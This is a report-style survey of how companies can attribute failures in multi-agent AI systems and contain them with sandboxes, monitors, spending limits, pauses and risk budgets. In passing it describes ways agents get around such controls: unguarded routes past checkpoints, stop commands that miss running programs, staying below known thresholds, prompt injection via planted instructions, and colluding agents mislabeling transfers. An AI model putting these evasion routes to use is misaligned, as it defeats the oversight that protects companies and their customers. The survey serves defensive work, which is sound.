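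Human experts also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every such step in each of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Sometimes the experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code.

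According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made AI models look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as errors. When they compared models with the whole range of expert opinion, most did far better than chance, and combining different models helped further. LongRCA Bench provides some support for this, since pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. A model that finds the official answer 24% or 30% of the time is therefore closer to human performance than it seems. This doesn't much help a company that needs one answer to decide which agent to restrict.

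An investigator can avoid assigning a single label by experimenting with the run instead of reading its log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restarts an agent from a chosen step many times and counts how often the bad outcome returns. In one test, an artificial process failed only if two steps both went wrong. Testing the steps one at a time exaggerated their combined effect, while a Shapley estimate gave them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. This method can therefore identify two steps as jointly responsible. Shah checked its accuracy only on artificial processes with known answers, so it is unclear how well it would work on a large fleet.

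### Explaining past harm and predicting future harm

All of these methods start from a run that has already failed, but a control has to act before the harm occurs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn that a decisive error may not be recognisable when it happens. They add that a fair test of early detection would give the method only the run so far and measure how promptly it issues warnings and how often they are false.

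Xu and Gao report a test that comes closer to this. The model reads a run one turn at a time and raises an alarm at the turn it identifies as the start of a failure. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each picked the right turn in 54.5% of the 55 natural failures. But every run in the test was a failure, so the scores do not measure how often the models would raise false alarms on sound runs. In a fleet that makes 200,000 payments a day, false alarms on 1% of them would stop 2,000 a day.

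Past failures are more useful for prediction when a company looks at them together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three methods were unreliable on individual failures, but all three correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most. In the TraceElephant data, roughly half of the failures came from agents that acted on outside systems, such as by browsing the web or editing code. Planning agents caused another 18–29%. A company that saw this pattern in its own records would have good reason to start its targeted controls with the agents that act on outside systems.

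The company should first consider how much work each agent does. Suppose one agent handled 80,000 jobs last year and caused 60 failures, while another handled 20,000 and caused 40. The first caused more failures, but the second is nearly three times as likely to fail on any given job. The company also needs to consider where the work goes after it restricts an agent. If the second agent's jobs pass to a third agent with the same weakness, the failures will continue.

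Rare, serious harms provide far fewer cases to learn from. The payment fleet described earlier would suffer only about seven serious losses a year among 73 million payments. Unless the seven had something in common, even a perfect explanation of each would be little help in predicting where the eighth will occur. How accurate the prediction must be depends on the consequences of restricting the wrong agents compared with those of restricting all of them.

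The benchmarks consist of tasks that visibly failed, such as questions with a wrong answer or software that did not pass its tests. When the shop exceeds its monthly limit by issuing 2,001 correct refunds of £50, an investigator has no failed task to start from. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well current methods would trace harm that builds up this way.

### What better records can and cannot fix

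Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how much records help an investigator by removing parts of them. With the full records, the investigator found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 19% when they hid the instructions and messages that each agent had received, and to 23% when they instead hid the description of the task, the agents and the system. The rate of finding the right agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 56% and 57% respectively. The researchers also re-examined Who&When, which records only what the agents produced, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of its failures.

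A company that wants better attribution should therefore give each agent a stable identity and log both what it receives and what it produces, including the raw output of its tools. It should also record provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from. Otherwise, an investigator may struggle to tell the agent that introduced a false figure from the five that repeated it. In the supplier fraud, an investigator could see from the provenance records that the new name on the approved list came from another agent's payment. The records would show how the two rules were connected, but somebody would still have to recognise the connection as a weakness.

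Being able to rerun a failure further raised the TraceElephant investigator's success at finding the step, from 30.3% to 33.3%. But commercial models can respond differently to the same input, so a replay may not follow the original run. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools because real ones have side effects, and an investigator cannot send a real payment 50 times to measure how often it goes wrong.

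Even a complete record has to be interpreted, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same record may support several accounts of why a run failed. More detail will settle some of these disagreements, but not those about what the agents should have done, like the one between the expert who expected a web search and the expert who did not.

Logging also cannot create a single source where none exists. The company with three ordering agents already knows the size and time of every order and what would have happened without each one, but removing only one agent would still not prevent the harm. The company can prevent it only by restricting several agents at once or limiting their combined spending.

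## Which controls cover a whole system, and how do they work?

The company with three ordering agents can prevent the overspending without deciding which agent is to blame. Every order has to go through the same account, so a limit on that account stops any order that would take the total past £100,000.

Airports screen every passenger at a shared checkpoint, so staff don't have to work out in advance which passengers are dangerous. For AI agents, the main shared points are network access, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), computing power, the developer's decision to release a model, and the power to stop it. Leaking payroll data, attacking another company's servers and copying itself to a rented machine are very different actions, but an agent needs an outbound connection for all of them. A company that blocks the connection stops all three, along with any harms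 nobody has listed that also need it.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to a model that may have learned the wrong goals in training. They propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might steal, and using monitoring and access control to limit the damage it can do. These controls don't require anyone to know the model's goals.

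### Closing the side doors

In computer security, the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, requires every access to a protected object to pass through a check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the check.

Software offers many ways around a checkpoint. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists several, including repeated attempts, alternative credentials, background programs and commands that an agent runs directly on the operating system. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds direct connections to tools and databases. It is easy to overestimate how many of these routes a checkpoint covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) originally claimed that a system checked all 123 paths from an agent to the machine, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test counted 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. Some unchecked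 paths are harmless, such as a request to read the list of available tools, but the paper also discloses six unguarded routes to the operating system.

A company can look for such gaps by first running the checkpoint in observation mode, which records what the checkpoint would have blocked but lets everything through. According to *ZeroGate*, this reveals missing connections and likely disruption to ordinary work, but cannot show that the checkpoint prevents harm.

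### Isolation with outbound traffic blocked by default

To isolate an agent, the company puts it in a sandbox, a contained environment with no network route of its own. The company then opens a single route from the sandbox to a gate, which drops any connection to an address that isn't on a list of approved destinations. The gate blocks by default because a list of forbidden sites would miss any site nobody had thought to forbid.

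*Grimlock* (2026) describes a design in which the host machine redirects all traffic into and out of the sandbox to a guard program, so the agent's own software cannot opt out. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) identifies two common weaknesses in such guards. A guard may cover an agent's official web tool but not the commands the agent runs on the operating system. It may also check only a website's name, although an attacker can change the address behind that name after the guard has approved it.

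Isolation limits data theft, attacks on outside systems and contact with attackers. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection. A bot then took messages from an attacker over Telegram through that connection. A gate without Telegram on its list of allowed services would have blocked those messages.

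Isolated agents can still do harm through approved destinations. The payment fleet has to reach its bank, so isolation does not change how likely its payments are to go wrong. Agents can also harm one another inside the sandbox. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that forcing a program's network traffic through a gate covers emails, payments and software releases, but not shared files or shared memory, which need separate controls. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a shared record of submissions, which a network gate would not have covered.

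Approval requirements also hinder ordinary work, because a programming agent cannot download a code library, and a research agent cannot search the web, until somebody approves the destination. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also allow harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this tension the "leakage problem".

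### Least privilege and tiered access

Least privilege limits what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. The company gives each agent its own identity, lists the operations its job requires and permits only those. For example, an agent that summarises invoices may read them but not pay them. If an agent passes part of its job to another agent, the second agent should receive only the permissions that part requires.

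These limits do little if the agent also holds credentials that let it bypass them. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore proposes a design in which agents hold no lasting privileges. An agent sends its request to a broker, which checks the request and makes the change with the broker's own credentials. The infrastructure rejects changes from any other source. The check also has to happen at the moment of action. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner cut its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it closed a deal above the new limit.

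Tiered access applies the same idea to users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, gives the example of verified medical researchers who receive a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. The higher tiers are targeted controls, because the developer must decide who qualifies for them. The lowest tier is closer to a system-wide control, since it restricts everyone who hasn't qualified, whatever they want to do.

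Least privilege limits the damage that one agent can do, but it doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions it properly holds. In the supplier fraud, both agents had exactly the permissions their jobs needed. An agent can also get around its limits by asking a more privileged agent to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible to this because the models tend to treat incoming requests as legitimate.

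The main drawbacks are administration and delay. Someone has to define each job in advance, and an agent that meets an unexpected problem has to wait for permission to solve it. Tiered access also requires users to prove who they are, which some will reasonably find intrusive.

### Monitoring of all activity

A monitoring system records what each agent receives and does, and an automatic detector scores the record for signs of trouble. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the action, ends the session or sends the case to a person.

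The detectors differ greatly in how much time and effort they take. The Frontier Model Forum describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They add very little delay, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. A second language model can read the text itself, but this takes time and computing power for every message. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow and may see private material. To save time and computing power, a developer can run a probe on everything and use the other methods only on the cases it flags.

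Monitoring can reveal a harm that nobody anticipated and help end it sooner, but only if somebody has time to respond. If the payment fleet's detector raises 2,000 alarms a day and a reviewer can examine 200, the company needs ten reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. Without such a limit, tired reviewers may start approving everything.

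A detector that scores each record separately misses the same risks as any other per-action check. The Frontier Model Forum warns that language-model detectors miss malicious requests that users split into harmless steps or spread across accounts.

### Limits on rate, volume and spending

A limit needs only a counter at a shared point, so nobody has to judge whether a particular action is harmful. Each action adds to the count, and once the count reaches the ceiling, the system delays or refuses further actions until the counting period ends.

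The protection depends on how quickly people respond. If agents can spend at most *r* pounds an hour and the company needs *h* hours to notice a fault and stop them, the loss is at most *r* × *h*. With a limit of £20,000 an hour and a response time of six hours, the company can lose up to £120,000. It can halve that figure by halving either the limit or the response time, but responding faster doesn't restrict any legitimate payments.

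The same method works for other resources. Reid and colleagues suggest caps on computing power, requests to other services and the number of agents that an agent can start. A cap on requests would have contained the agents in Anthropic's test that sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a fixed lifespan, so that forgotten agents eventually shut down.

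Limits do little against harms that take only a few actions. One email can leak an entire payroll file. Agents may also learn to operate just below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, although honest users would find it hard to plan around a limit they can't see.

The closer a limit is to normal activity, the more it disrupts ordinary work. If the shop usually refunds £60,000 a month, a £100,000 ceiling has no effect until the shop recalls a faulty product and refund claims exceed the ceiling. Customers with valid claims would then have to wait. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a small fee for each interaction between agents, which would discourage floods of trivial requests but allow valuable ones. A risk budget goes further by charging each action for its expected harm.

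### Pauses, change freezes and rollback

To pause a fleet, the company stops assigning work, withdraws the agents' credentials, ends the running programs and verifies that they have ended. Verification is necessary because, according to *Ring-0 by Default*, a stop command may identify only a wrapper around a program, so the system can report a successful stop while the program inside keeps running. The command also has to reach any agents that the original agents started. Tomašev and colleagues add that the company needs a safe way to resume work if the alarm was false.

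A pause limits how long harm lasts, whatever its source, but it also stops all useful work. This can be dangerous when people depend on the agents. Reid and colleagues mention a trial in which the Australian telecommunications company Telstra uses agents to detect and repair network outages. Pausing these agents during an outage could prolong it.

A change freeze is less disruptive because the agents continue working, but nobody may change their models, instructions, tools or permissions. This keeps out new faults and gives investigators a stable system to study. But it leaves existing faults in place and delays repairs unless the company allows exceptions. Agents that learn from shared files may also keep changing one another's behaviour during the freeze.

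Rollback undoes some of the harm. The company saves copies of its files and records at regular intervals. After a failure, it restores the last undamaged copy and loses any good work done since. This works for code and databases that the company controls, but it cannot unsend an email. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent makes a commitment to another organisation, the agent's owner cannot reverse it alone. A waiting period before a transaction becomes final, like the bank's one-hour hold, gives the company a chance to cancel it.

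The company would not need to pause the whole fleet if it knew where the fault was. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that tracks which agents have used one another's output, so that after an alarm it can hold only the agents that the faulty data may have reached. But the method requires a known or suspected origin. If the company names the wrong one, it will hold the wrong agents, and if it cannot name one, it may have to pause everything.

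### Staged or withheld release

A developer can also limit risk before most people have access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a small group of outside users first tries the model under strict monitoring. Access may then expand to verified commercial customers, to researchers and finally to the public. At each stage, the developer studies how people use the model and what goes wrong before deciding whether to continue. It can also stop early or never release the model.

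Staging reduces the number of people who encounter a flaw that testing missed. It works less well for rare failures. If one payment in ten million goes badly wrong, a trial of a million payments has about a one in ten chance of revealing such a failure. A small trial may also miss harms that arise only when large numbers of agents interact.

Withholding a model doesn't protect against the developer's own use of it, since agents running on the model can still act on the company's systems. A model is even harder to control once the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people who have downloaded them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Delaying a release also makes people with good uses for the model wait.

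### A shared checkpoint for different agents

These controls are harder to apply when a fleet contains agents of different kinds. One may click buttons on a screen, another may send requests directly to a service, and a third may use tools from another vendor. *OpenAgentFlow*, by Chen and colleagues, routes every agent's actions through a shared checkpoint just before they take effect. The system translates each action into a common format that records the agent, the action, its target, its content and the source of that content.

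The checkpoint first applies explicit rules, such as a ban on a scheduling agent opening the contact list. It then compares the content with sensitive data from earlier in the session. If the case is still unresolved, it assesses what the action means. Cases that remain unresolved or require review go to a final stage. At any stage, the checkpoint can allow, block or rewrite the action.

In the payroll leak described earlier, the checkpoint could record the figures when the accounting agent read them and recognise them when the sales agent tried to email them to a customer. It wouldn't need the sales agent to report where the figures came from. The company can also add a rule centrally without modifying any agent.

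Chen and colleagues tested the system on their own two sets of cases, the public benchmark AgentDojo-Traj, and agents operating a simulated Android phone.

| Test | Cases | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| General collection | 300 | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| Threat collection | 200 | 96.08% | 6.38% |
| AgentDojo-Traj | 1,220 | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Android, live operation | 98 | 82.50% | 3.45% |

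The result on the public benchmark is the stronger evidence, because the researchers didn't write those cases themselves. The staged system missed 12 of 352 unsafe actions and stopped 17 of 868 safe ones. When the researchers gave every action directly to the language model that handles the final stage, the model missed only 5 unsafe actions but stopped 99 safe ones. They credit the staged design with raising overall accuracy from 91.48% to 97.62%. A company that fears a leak much more than a delay might still prefer the model alone.

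Much of the benefit seems to come from the shared history. On the general collection, an existing tool called AgentSpec handled 279 of the 300 cases correctly when it had a record of the session, compared with 282 for OpenAgentFlow. Most of OpenAgentFlow's errors came from missing disguised sensitive data or flagging harmless data that looked sensitive.

The rule and data checks each take less than half a millisecond in 99% of cases, but 41% of the benchmark's actions also needed the final review. Wrongly stopped actions are a larger concern for a busy fleet. At the benchmark's rate of 1.96%, a fleet that makes 200,000 sound payments a day would have about 3,900 of them stopped.

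The Android result suggests that performance may be worse in live use, where roughly one attack in six got through. The system also covers only actions that pass through its checkpoint. Its memory lasts a single session, so it could miss a supplier fraud spread over several weeks, or refunds that gradually exceed a monthly limit.

### Four layers for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a much broader design. Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, will first emerge from a network of narrower agents that combine their skills. Because tests of individual agents might not reveal this, the researchers propose regulating the market in which the agents deal with one another, using four layers of protection.

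Market design sets the rules of the environment. Agents would trade inside a sandbox connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. If activity became dangerous, automatic circuit breakers could slow particular agents or, in extreme cases, pause all nonessential activity.

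Baseline agent safety would require each agent, as a condition of entry, to resist attacks, stop when an authorised overseer told it to, and operate inside its own smaller sandbox. Monitoring and oversight would then be used to look for dangers the rules had missed, such as a group of agents suddenly solving problems none of its members could solve alone. Independent human overseers would have the authority to intervene. Regulation would add pressure from outside the market through legal liability, insurance, international standards and measures to stop any group of agents from accumulating too much power.

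The proposal has several weaknesses, which the researchers largely acknowledge. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so less careful competitors could undercut it. The researchers suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Human approval may become impractical at high volumes, and a capable system might manipulate the people giving it. The central infrastructure is also a tempting target, because whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

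Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of the market design, and they say many of its measures are not yet fully developed. OpenAgentFlow has been tested, but it governs only the agents of one user or company. The market design would cover dealings between many owners, where a single company's checkpoint is not enough.

### Where one company's reach ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that all the interacting agents share. The tier determines who can operate a system-wide control.

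Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can isolate them, restrict their permissions, monitor them, cap their spending and pause them on its own authority. A company may wrongly believe it is in this position. For example, if it builds a customer service agent to deal with people, and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the combined system includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

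Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, as in an online marketplace. Each seller can pause its own agents but not its competitors', and cannot see enough of the market to notice that its agents are part of a harmful pattern. The marketplace controls the shared points, so it can restrict agents to approved channels, require a delay before transactions take effect, or suspend trading when many agents suddenly act alike. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers for similar reasons. Automated trading contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which temporarily erased about $1 trillion from the value of US shares.

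If one company in such a market limits how much its agents take from a shared resource, other companies' agents may take more. Reid and colleagues conclude that the common framework has to enforce these limits. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. They leave these risks out of their technical plan, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

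In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no single authority governs them all. A company can still protect itself by treating every other agent as untrusted and giving its own agent a narrow job, such as helping customers choose from a product catalogue, but this makes the agent much less useful for anything else. If the company wants a general-purpose agent that can interact with unfamiliar agents, it has to rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, much of which is still immature.

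Even a simple limit on each agent's activity is weak, because one person may control many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents per person. An effective limit would have to apply to each owner, which would require a trusted organisation to issue and verify identities. Reid and colleagues compare such an organisation to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites, and find no equivalent for agents.

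If a failure spreads through several platforms, each operator can halt only its own. To stop them all, the operators would have to agree in advance on who may call the halt, how the others will respond and how to restore their systems together. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought operators together to do this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business.

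## Can a shared budget cap total risk?

A £100,000 limit on the ordering account counts a fully refundable order the same as a signed contract for that amount, although the order puts hardly any money at risk and the contract may put all of it at risk. If the limit is low enough to be safe for contracts, it will block many harmless orders. A risk budget avoids this by counting the loss each action could cause instead of its face value. It caps the total possible loss over a period, and the system deducts each action's share before the action takes effect.

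Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, describes such a budget for a fleet of agents and tests it in a simulation. In the main example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each of which handles one product line and can place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Normally the agents buy at different times and stay well within that limit. Then an alert about a supplier's rising prices gives every agent a good reason to buy at once. Each order passes its own check, but together the orders commit the company to far more than anybody approved.

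### How the system charges an action

The charge is an estimate of the loss that would remain after the company had cancelled, refunded or otherwise recovered what it could. If *v* is the price of an order and *r* is the fraction the company recovers, the loss is *v*(1 − *r*). Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the charge is set cautiously, at the amount the loss should exceed only one time in twenty.

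In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's price on average, but one time in twenty it recovers less than 48%. The charge is therefore 52% of the price. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the budget, although its average loss is $5,000.

A registry and a pricing service, both outside the agent's control, determine the charge for each action. The registry identifies the type of action from the tool and the request's destination and format, and the pricing service supplies the charge for that type. If the registry can't identify the action, the system applies the highest charge among the types that fit. An agent under an attacker's control can still request a final transfer, but it can't label the transfer refundable to lower the charge.

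The system keeps separate ledgers for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to, and for the "tenant", the company or customer that owns the whole fleet. When an agent proposes an action, the system obtains the action's charge and, on each ledger, adds it to the charges for completed actions and those reserved for actions in progress. If the total would exceed the budget on any ledger, the system refuses the action and leaves all the ledgers unchanged. Otherwise, it reserves the charge on all three and lets the agent proceed.

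The system does all this as one indivisible step, finishing one request before starting the next. Suppose the tenant has used $245,000 of its $250,000 and two agents request $4,000 each at the same moment. The first request takes the total to $249,000 and the second fails. If the system checked both requests before recording either, both would pass and the total would reach $253,000.

Once the action is complete, the system moves its charge from "reserved" to "committed". If the agent cancels the action or the company reverses it, the system releases the charge. The budget refills after a set period, which can be short to limit sudden bursts or long to limit slow campaigns. A person can approve an action that would exceed the budget, but the charge goes to a separate account, so the records show that somebody chose to take the extra risk.

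The bookkeeping is fast. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second in a test on a single machine, though a real system would also have to save each entry and keep several machines in agreement. Mohammadi warns that if the machines reconcile their ledgers only afterwards, they can report overspending but can't prevent it.

### The purchasing fleet

Each run of the simulation lasts 1,000 time steps. The fifty agents together propose roughly 25 orders in ordinary conditions, and the price alert adds about 125 more within 50 steps. A typical order is worth about $15,000.

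With only per-action checks, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, and its average loss was about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the budget, it never exceeded the tolerance, and its average loss was $120,000, or about 48% of the tolerance. The loss is so far below the limit because the budget cautiously charges each order more than its average loss. A budget of $250,000 covers about 24 orders of $20,000, which lose an average of $5,000 each, or $120,000 in total.

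The budget kept losses at about 0.48 times the tolerance for every fleet size. With per-action checks alone, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 agents lost 48 times. These multiples grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 throughout. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably bear a larger loss, so the 48-fold figure is mainly a warning to companies that add agents without reconsidering their total exposure.

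A circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, did much worse than the budget. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance with instant loss data, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late. By the time the late data arrived, the burst was over, so the breaker achieved little. Instant data seems unrealistic for purchases, since a company may need days to learn how much it can recover.

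The budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. Per-action checks let the whole amount through, but the budget stopped the transfers at $459,000. The number of transfers made no difference, because small transfers use as much of the budget as one large transfer of the same total. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount transferred to $200,000.

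Counting each type of action against the budget at its own rate also allowed more useful work. When the fleet handled a mix of refundable and final transactions, the budget let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value did. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

These results show that the bookkeeping works, but they are a weak test of whether the charges are accurate. The simulation set the charges from the same known distribution it used to generate the losses, whereas a real company would have to estimate its charges from experience.

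### Wrong prices and wrong labels

When Mohammadi halved the charges, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget gave almost the same result, 33%, because either change lets through twice as many orders. But a manager who doubles the budget knows about it, whereas if the charges are too low, the total in the ledger stays within the limit and nobody has reason to worry until the losses arrive.

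A company would quickly notice if its charges were far too high, because its agents would almost stop buying. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side when in doubt. This may be hard to sustain, because staff will complain about refused orders and press for lower charges, while nobody will complain that a charge is too low.

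A company can correct its charges by comparing them with settlement receipts, which show how much money it recovered. This works for common transactions, but it may take years to collect enough receipts for rare losses.

Labels can be wrong too. When the simulated system mislabeled colluding agents' final transfers as refundable, the agents could move $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry should prevent agents from deliberately mislabeling transfers, but the company then has to trust the registry, the people who write each tool's description, and the pricing service.

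### Losses that arrive together

The charges are also based on the assumption that the loss on one order is unrelated to the loss on the next. This assumption can fail if a price alert prompts all fifty agents to buy at once. If the company then tries to cancel or resell everything, it may recover much less on every order.

To test this, Mohammadi reduced the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger total stayed within the budget. If each order is charged at 52% of its price, a $250,000 budget covers about $480,000 of orders. These orders normally lose about $120,000, but they would lose an average of $360,000 if the agents placed all of them during such a burst.

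Raising the charges during a burst helps only if the system detects the burst almost immediately. With a five-step delay in a 50-step burst, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs. A ten-step delay was as bad as having no detector.

To test whether real agents act alike in this way, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents attempting the same task chose the same external actions, such as refunds, far more often than expected by chance. In AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks encountered the same instruction planted by an attacker. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

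The AgentDojo result is more informative because agents with the same customer request would naturally take the same action. It supports the claim that a shared trigger can make a varied fleet act alike. But neither benchmark measures how much money a company would recover, so the fall from 75% to 25% remains an assumption.

### When the whole is riskier than its parts

The charge in this design is a value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance. An investment's losses should exceed its 95% value-at-risk only 5% of the time. Banks like the measure because it expresses very different risks in one unit, money. However, adding up the figures for separate risks can give misleading results.

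*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives an example with two bonds. Each normally pays 100, but has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90. The two never fail together. Each bond pays 98.9 on average. The worst 5% of outcomes for one bond are the payments of 70 and 90, and value-at-risk is the smallest loss among these, 8.9 below the average. For both bonds together, there is a 6% chance that one pays 70 and the other 100, so the value-at-risk is 27.8, which is more than the 17.8 obtained by adding the separate figures.

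A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a whole is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Value-at-risk lacks this property, so a ledger that adds up charges may show less risk than the fleet has. Acerbi and colleagues note that banks often add up the figures from separate desks anyway, because calculating the risk of the whole firm is so difficult.

The problem is worst for rare, severe losses. Suppose that in the payment fleet described earlier, where one payment in ten million goes badly wrong, each failure costs £1 million. The 95% value-at-risk of a single payment is zero, because the chance of a loss is far below 5%. A budget that charged each payment its value-at-risk would therefore never run out, even though the fleet makes 73 million payments a year and its expected annual loss is about £7.3 million.

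The company could instead charge the average loss to the budget, which is 10p a payment. Average losses add up correctly even when the losses are related, but they don't show how large the losses could be on a bad day. Acerbi and colleagues recommend expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It is always subadditive, meaning the combined figure is never more than the sum of the separate ones. For the two bonds, it is 20.9 each and 27.8 together, and for a single payment in the example it is £2.

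Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* describes two independent losses for which value-at-risk is not subadditive at any confidence level. Both follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large losses are relatively common. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that value-at-risk is subadditive in most relevant situations, and cites results for several kinds of investment with heavy losses. But this defence concerns returns on financial assets, and many agent actions are more like the bonds, since they usually cause no loss and occasionally cause a large one.

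Mohammadi acknowledges the problem and writes that the budget could use expected shortfall instead. That would help with rare losses, but it wouldn't by itself fix the failures in the price-alert test. The charges in that test were too low because they were calculated from ordinary days, when the company recovers most of its money. Any other measure calculated from those days could be too low for the same reason.

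### Ordinary work after a burst

Even if the budget counts each order's risk correctly, it can stop harmless work. In the simulation, a budget equal to the tolerance let through all the ordinary orders before the alert and 14% of the orders in the burst. But the steel orders in the burst used up what remained, so ordinary orders afterwards, including those from a different agent that buys printer paper, had to wait until the budget refilled.

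An attacker could cause this deliberately by making agents reserve budget that they never use. Expiring reservations and a separate budget for each workflow would help. In a simulation where one workflow went out of control, limiting it to 60% of the total budget let 89% of another workflow's orders go through, up from 48%.

Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after a burst, but added $75,000 of exposure. This might look worse to the company than it does in the results, because Mohammadi counts a run as exceeding the tolerance only if unapproved losses exceed it, while the company has to bear the approved losses too.

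Choosing the length of the budget period involves a similar compromise. When the budget refilled three times, 72% of a slow campaign of spending got through. A single budget for the whole campaign either blocked far too much or had no effect. The simulation probably exaggerates the disruption because it never returned charges to the budget after a refund.

### What other systems add up

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) keeps running totals for a single task instead of a fleet. It is designed mainly to stop prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. For example, a planted log entry might lead an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is permitted.

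RATION counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the text it processes. It compares each count with a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. If a count exceeds the threshold, the system holds the next action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. After four such interventions, the threshold is about five times the original, so it works more as a repeated warning than as a cap. Limits that the user states, such as a maximum of three emails, are firm.

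The running totals helped on one benchmark, AgentDyn. Without any defence, 53.7% of attacks succeeded. User-stated limits on single actions reduced this to 22.4%, and user-stated totals reduced it to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools brought it to 5.9%, and the counts based on past runs brought it to 1.4%, but those counts also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecommunications tasks of another benchmark, adding the counts did not change the attackers' success rate of 6.4%.

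RATION would probably not have stopped the purchasing fleet. Each agent proposes only about three orders in a run, so the fleet would look like fifty normal tasks.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, comes closer to a budget for losses. The system charges the budget for the extra loss an action could cause compared with a safe alternative, such as drafting a payment for a person to approve. If the budget can't cover the charge, the system takes the alternative. Each budget covers what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, for example one merchant's dealings with one customer over a set period.

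In an early version of the system, a $500 refund had a charge of 675 units and exceeded a budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons were each small enough to be free. Chen closed this gap by basing the charge on the total given to each customer. The charge became 1.5 units for every dollar of that total above $50, so ten coupons also had a charge of 675. If the system had charged the coupons one at a time, seven would still have fitted within the budget, so it calculates the charge for the whole set before issuing any. The protection depends on where the company draws the boundaries between budgets, because a price alert could affect fifty suppliers without exhausting any one supplier's budget.

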